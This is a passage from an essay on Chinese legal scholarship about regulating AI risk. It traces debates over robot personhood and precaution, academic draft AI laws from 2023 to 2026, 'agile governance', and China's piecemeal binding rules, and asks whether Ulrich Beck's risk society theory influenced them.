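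Ma also gave the public a larger role than Zhang and Li did. Consumers can complain, criticise platforms publicly, take part in settling disputes and go to court, and he thought this pressure could improve how both companies and regulators behave. Much of this is what Beck meant by sub-politics, though Ma does not use the term or cite Beck. He cites one essay from *The Risk Society and Beyond*, a collection on Beck's theory, but only for a remark about the blurred boundary between machines and living things.

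### Were the lawyers inventing problems?

Liu Yanhong thought much of this literature worthless. She complained that lawyers had attached the label "artificial intelligence" to anything automatic. Some had written about theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China installed its first cash machine in 1987. Others built their arguments on the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, which newspapers called a killing by a robot. Liu replied that the machine had only run its automatic program, so the death was an ordinary industrial accident.

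Liu was harshest about robot personhood. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot named Sophia, and some lawyers treated this as a challenge to the legal system. Liu called it a publicity stunt. She also ridiculed the proposal to punish robots by deleting their data or altering their programs, since repair shops do both every day. Punishment cannot hurt or deter a machine that feels no pain.

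Her objection to prevention was more limited. She accepted that a legislature might reasonably punish dangerous conduct before harm occurs, because such laws apply to people and may deter them. But she rejected prevention aimed at an "imaginary subject" that might appear in some unknown year. If machines became cleverer than people and independent of them, she asked, why would they obey rules written by today's lawyers? She compared writing such rules to legislating for aliens.

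Liu mentions neither Wu nor Beck in her footnotes, and part of her criticism does not apply to Wu, who also refused to treat robots as persons. Her criticism does apply to the principle that law should prevent even unlikely disasters, because it raises the question of how unlikely a disaster can be before planning for it wastes effort. She also relied on advanced AI seeming distant, which is a weaker argument now that the technology has moved much faster than she expected. Her argument about punishment does not depend on when advanced AI arrives.

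Sun had answered part of the charge a year earlier. He argued that making a law requires a settled technology and a clear need, whereas studying a problem requires only that the problem be real or a realistic prospect. He thought it was too early to make robots legal persons and wanted to change existing law as little as possible, but he saw no reason to delay the research. This is a good defence of the scholarship, but it does not support Wu's principle, which concerns what the law should do.

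The criminal lawyer Liu Renwen (劉仁文, 2020) replied directly in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("Criminal risks of intelligent agents and the attribution of responsibility"), a symposium paper published in Japan. He called the risks a "real problem", citing incidents that included the Volkswagen death, a Chinese case in which criminals used AI to defeat the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber cars. These incidents show that automated systems can hurt people, but not that the cases need new law. Liu Yanhong had already dismissed the Volkswagen death as an ordinary accident.

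Liu Renwen agreed with her that robots cannot bear guilt. He proposed dealing with them through security measures, which criminal law uses against a continuing danger and which do not depend on blame. If evidence showed that a system had seriously harmed people and would go on doing so, a court could consult technical experts and order the removal of the danger without finding the machine guilty of a crime. This approach is preventive, but it starts from an injury and proof of further risk, so regulators would need much less foresight than under Wu's principle.

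Wu also warned of job losses at the time. Sun quotes a piece on the Tencent Research Institute's website in which Wu said that intelligent robots might take over work with fixed rules and standard answers. Later lawyers have paid less attention to machines replacing people. *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of AI risk"), an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that the focus of AI law has moved from replacement to risk. It proposes that tort law deal with most commercial harms after they happen, and that the state regulate AI providers mainly for national security and major public safety.

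The complaint about exaggerated fear is still being made. *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (June 2026), argues that people who call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation often treat separate risks as if they would all arrive at once. The resulting regulation, it argues, is based on "risk anxiety" and doesn't account for how much AI systems differ in ability and use. The essay does not dismiss the dangers as imaginary, as Liu Yanhong does, and traces many of them to a mismatch between what a system has the power to do and how well it understands its actions.

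## Draft AI laws and the question of influence, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Chinese academics began to publish complete drafts of an AI law. The drafts have no official standing, but lawmakers may borrow from them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that experts had already helped shape the country's Personal Information Protection Law. The drafts are a good place to look for any influence of risk society theory on Chinese AI legislation.

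Evidence that risk society theory influenced a draft AI law would be a citation in the draft or its explanatory notes, use of the theory in the drafters' own writing, or a provision that no other source explains. A general aim of preventing harm would not show this influence, since the State Council had already called for prevention in 2017 for its own reasons.

### A power grid on the negative list

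The earliest of these drafts is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Under it, a National AI Office would decide which AI products and services need a permit and keep a negative list of them.

Suppose the office lists systems that run power grids, and a company wants to build one. The company needs a permit before it starts development. It must be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and have specialists in safety and human supervision, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. It submits these details with a security assessment. The office checks the papers within 10 working days, then has 45 days to decide, or 55 if it needs more time, and must give reasons for a refusal.

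The permit covers a fixed period and a fixed use. If an upgrade or a new group of users changes the risk, the company has to apply again. It must test the system before launch, keep its risk records for at least three years, carry out an audit every two years and make sure people can take over from the system at any time.

If the system wrongly cuts off a district's electricity, the company must fix the fault, tell users and report to the authorities. If the fault arose in development, the developers must also warn other suppliers and withdraw the product until they have solved the problem. Officials can summon the company, demand an outside audit and suspend its permit after a major incident. They can revoke the permit if the company misses the deadline for corrections or has another incident. A supplier of an unlisted product still has general duties such as testing and risk management,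 but otherwise only has to file its details within 10 working days of launch.

The draft also makes it easier to claim compensation, because a company that breaches its duties and causes damage must pay unless it proves it was not at fault. But the draft does not change who must prove causation. If three companies' systems all complied with their permits and caused the blackout only in combination, the residents would be in much the same position as the families living among Beck's ten chimneys. If the drafters had started from organised irresponsibility, they would probably have dealt with this case.

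### Where the provisions came from

The articles of version 1.0 mention neither Beck nor the risk society. This proves little, because statutes rarely name theorists. However, Article 15 does name a source, since it commits the state to carrying out the 2017 AI development plan. Article 3 repeats the official formula that the state should coordinate development and security. (The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security.)

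Other provisions come from recent Chinese statutes. Article 23 requires the office to consider how much a product matters to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it or obtained it illegally. Article 21 of the Data Security Law of 2021 uses almost the same words to grade data. The test suits stolen data better than AI, because it concerns harm from sabotage and misuse. Beck was mainly concerned with harm from technology that works as intended and has official approval.

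The provision closest to Beck, who wanted outsiders to scrutinise laboratories, is Article 43. It would require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, to set up an independent supervisory body made up mostly of outsiders and publish an annual social responsibility report. Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law already imposed nearly the same duties on large internet platforms, so the similarity to Beck's ideas may not reflect his influence.

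The drafters could also draw on the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, requires transparency about some others and leaves most alone. Version 1.0 has similar rules on technical documentation, quality management and human intervention, and also requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but it does not copy the EU's tiers.

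### What the drafters wrote

In May 2024 a Beihang University journal published a symposium by Yang Jianjun and colleagues (杨建军等, 2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). Its eight contributors included people behind both main drafts. None of the eight mentions Beck, Wu Handong or the risk society.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences presented version 2.0 of the Model Law, which had come out that April. He said the group had avoided risk tiers because AI was changing quickly, and unclear boundaries between tiers would make it harder for companies to plan and raise their costs. Version 2.0 keeps permits for listed products but requires unlisted services to file only if they have enough users. Companies that only research and develop unlisted products do not have to file. Zhou also wanted tax credits for spending on safety.

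Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law presented the rival scholars' draft, which a group from seven universities had published in March 2024. The draft puts the heaviest duties on "critical AI", meaning AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of ability. In support of light regulation, Zhang quoted a newspaper report of talks between Premier Li Qiang and German business leaders: "not developing is the greatest insecurity".

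Wang and colleagues call the Model Law precautionary and the scholars' draft more flexible. The scholars' draft has no negative list, and its special duties apply only once a product counts as critical. Developers of critical AI are liable unless they show that they were not at fault, while claimants against ordinary AI companies must prove fault. The draft also promotes insurance for AI risks, which is hard to reconcile with Beck's claim that insurers could not cover the defining dangers of a risk society.

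The symposium contributions don't mention Beck, but they are short and have few footnotes, so the omission is not conclusive. They do, however, mention the EU's AI Act, an American executive order, several Chinese data laws and speeches by Chinese leaders. They also use the term "agile governance" (敏捷治理), an approach associated with Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Its supporters want regulators to work with companies, start with light rules and revise them as the technology changes. A national expert committee that Xue chaired made agile governance one of China's AI governance principles in 2019.

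Zhang used "agile governance" to describe tiers that officials can adjust over time. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, used it to describe cooperation with companies and leniency towards those that later comply. A drafter used the term to explain a draft, so it passes the test that risk society theory fails. Agile governance partly resembles Beck's preference for technologies that leave room to correct mistakes, but it applies the idea to rules and involves more trust in the regulator.

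Beck's influence could still be too diffuse to show up in citations. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang wrote that risk prevention had become the "general paradigm" of AI law research, and complained that scholars often overlooked innovation. Wu and others may have helped make prevention seem the obvious starting point. But official policy would probably have had the same effect without them, and all of the provisions above can be explained without the theory.

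### Objections to a law built around risk

Some scholars think risk is the wrong basis for an AI law. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of AI risk"), Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东, 2024) of Renmin University argues that the EU's AI Act combines two different problems, unsafe products and violations of fundamental rights, and sorts both into rigid and unscientific tiers. He blames the attempt to regulate all AI risks uniformly. He thinks China should regulate by context, using the rules of each industry and existing legal relationships, and should focus on whoever uses the AI or builds it into a product.

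Ding would treat public authorities differently from companies, for which he mostly prefers liability after harm has occurred. This distinction is sensible because people can usually stop dealing with a bad company but still have to rely on a badly run benefits office. His reliance on tort law is less convincing where many systems contribute to one injury, because the victims may be unable to show which system caused it. His exceptions for national security and major public safety cover some of the worst cases, but not large numbers of small losses with no clear cause.

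Sun Xiaoxia (孫笑俠) of Zhejiang University, who wrote the June 2026 essay against "risk anxiety", wants the law to compare what a system can do (能), how well it understands and judges (智), and the task it is given (事). An opaque, highly autonomous model may do little harm in a game but a great deal in medical diagnosis. Sun says the EU looks mainly at the task. He thinks it may therefore over-regulate immature systems and under-regulate highly autonomous ones whose risks spread across several fields.

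Sun also argues that advocates of strict regulation commit something like the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that several events are more likely to happen together than one of them is alone. If three independent harms each have a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all three is only 0.8 per cent, as Sun's argument suggests, but the chance of at least one is about 49 per cent. A legislature may have good reason to act on the risk of at least one harm even if it never expects them all to happen together.

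Sun's own scheme is also closer to the EU's than he suggests, because officials would still sort AI largely by field. He would put human judgement first in courts and schools, set strict safety standards for medicine and driving, stress fairness in finance and public administration, and allow more freedom in media and industry. Officials would also have to measure a system's judgement. Sun admits this is difficult, but he proposes testing its reasoning, its explanations, and its ability to transfer knowledge and correct itself.

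Sun's ideas have reached a draft law. In October 2026, *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (红星新闻, Red Star News, 2026) reported on a 99-article draft from Zhejiang University, cut down from 174. Sun, who heads one of the institutes behind the draft, gave the outlet the same account of AI risk and said restriction alone was not the answer. Scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many pre-launch procedures.

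A second version followed on 7 November. According to Yang Feng (杨峰, 2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, it adds detail on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. If an agent orders the wrong takeaway, for example, the law must determine whether the user bears the cost. This is a question about authority and contracts, to which risk society theory has little to contribute.

### An AI Chernobyl

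Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, had already argued for precaution in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance"). He starts from reflexive modernisation and treats Chernobyl as a warning of what AI could do. He takes the theory from Giddens, does not cite Beck, and cites Wu's 2017 article only for a point about how AI uses data.

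Weng argues for acting early mainly because some AI decisions are irreversible. An automated system can perceive, decide and act in a fraction of a second, leaving no time to correct a small error. Liability after the event then comes too late, and the courts may be unable to determine who was responsible. He also warns that people may not understand a system's decisions. Doctors, for example, may not know why a diagnostic system treats a rare symptom as important.

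His proposals begin with a safety threshold, the point beyond which people can no longer control a system. Engineers would adjust it continually, using data on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past accidents. They would have to explain each change to outside reviewers, and the company would tell users the current safety level and compensate them for losses caused by a downgrade. Regulators would also plan for the worst case. Critical systems would have a physical cut-off that software could not override, and a city's management system would have a simple offline version to keep water and electricity running if the main one failed.

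This is a stronger answer to Ding than to Sun, who also accepts strict safety standards where lives are at stake. The weakness in Weng's argument is that he wants designers to treat extreme scenarios as certain rather than unlikely. A regulator who treats every imaginable disaster as certain cannot decide which one to spend money on first. An offline backup for the water supply is a good idea even if a disaster is unlikely. Monthly audits of every model that can write code, which Weng also proposes, are harder to justify now that general-purpose models routinely do so.

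### Binding rules and the missing national law

China's binding AI rules have developed differently from the scholars' drafts. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The 2023 generative AI rules require services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. By August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, companies had registered more than 2,500 algorithms and AI services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

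A case in *Procuratorial Daily*'s *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (检察日报, 2026) shows what this focus on content means in practice. In August 2025, prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would draw soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes, and objected that this damaged the military's image. Chinese regulators watch this kind of output closely, though few people would call it a high-risk use of AI.

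The rules now cover much more than content, but they still have no general tier of high-risk AI. In August 2026 the legislature considered a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would create a safety regime for self-driving cars (*People's Daily*, 2026). In April 2026 the government issued measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. A draft from December 2025 had proposed requiring reminders after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over if a user talked about suicide. These duties address particular harms, such as emotional dependence, and the regulator could write them without first ranking every use of AI by risk.

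Regulating one risk at a time is fast. The measures on human-like AI took about four months from public draft to final text, while a general AI law has been on official agendas since 2023. But Beck's objection to the German pesticide decree, which set limits for each substance separately, also applies here. A companion chatbot that gives medical advice and spends its user's money could comply with three sets of rules without anyone examining the combined risks of these functions.

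A national AI law could close this gap, but none exists yet. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The State Council's 2026 plan, which *Legal Daily* (法治日报, 2026) quotes in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Put innovation and development first"), calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Under the legislature's 2026 plan, the relevant bodies are to research and draft such legislation, but the plan sets no date for considering it.

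Officials and scholars still disagree about when to legislate. *Procuratorial Daily* describes a shift towards setting rules before problems arise, but the experts it interviewed cited the Collingridge dilemma, not Beck. According to the dilemma, a technology is easiest to control while its harms are still hard to foresee, and controlling it becomes expensive once they are clear. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told *Legal Daily* that China should continue with rules for separate fields and pass a unified law when it better understands how AI develops, how industry uses it and how existing rules work. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. The next day, Caixin (2026) noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that China still had no national law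 devoted to AI.
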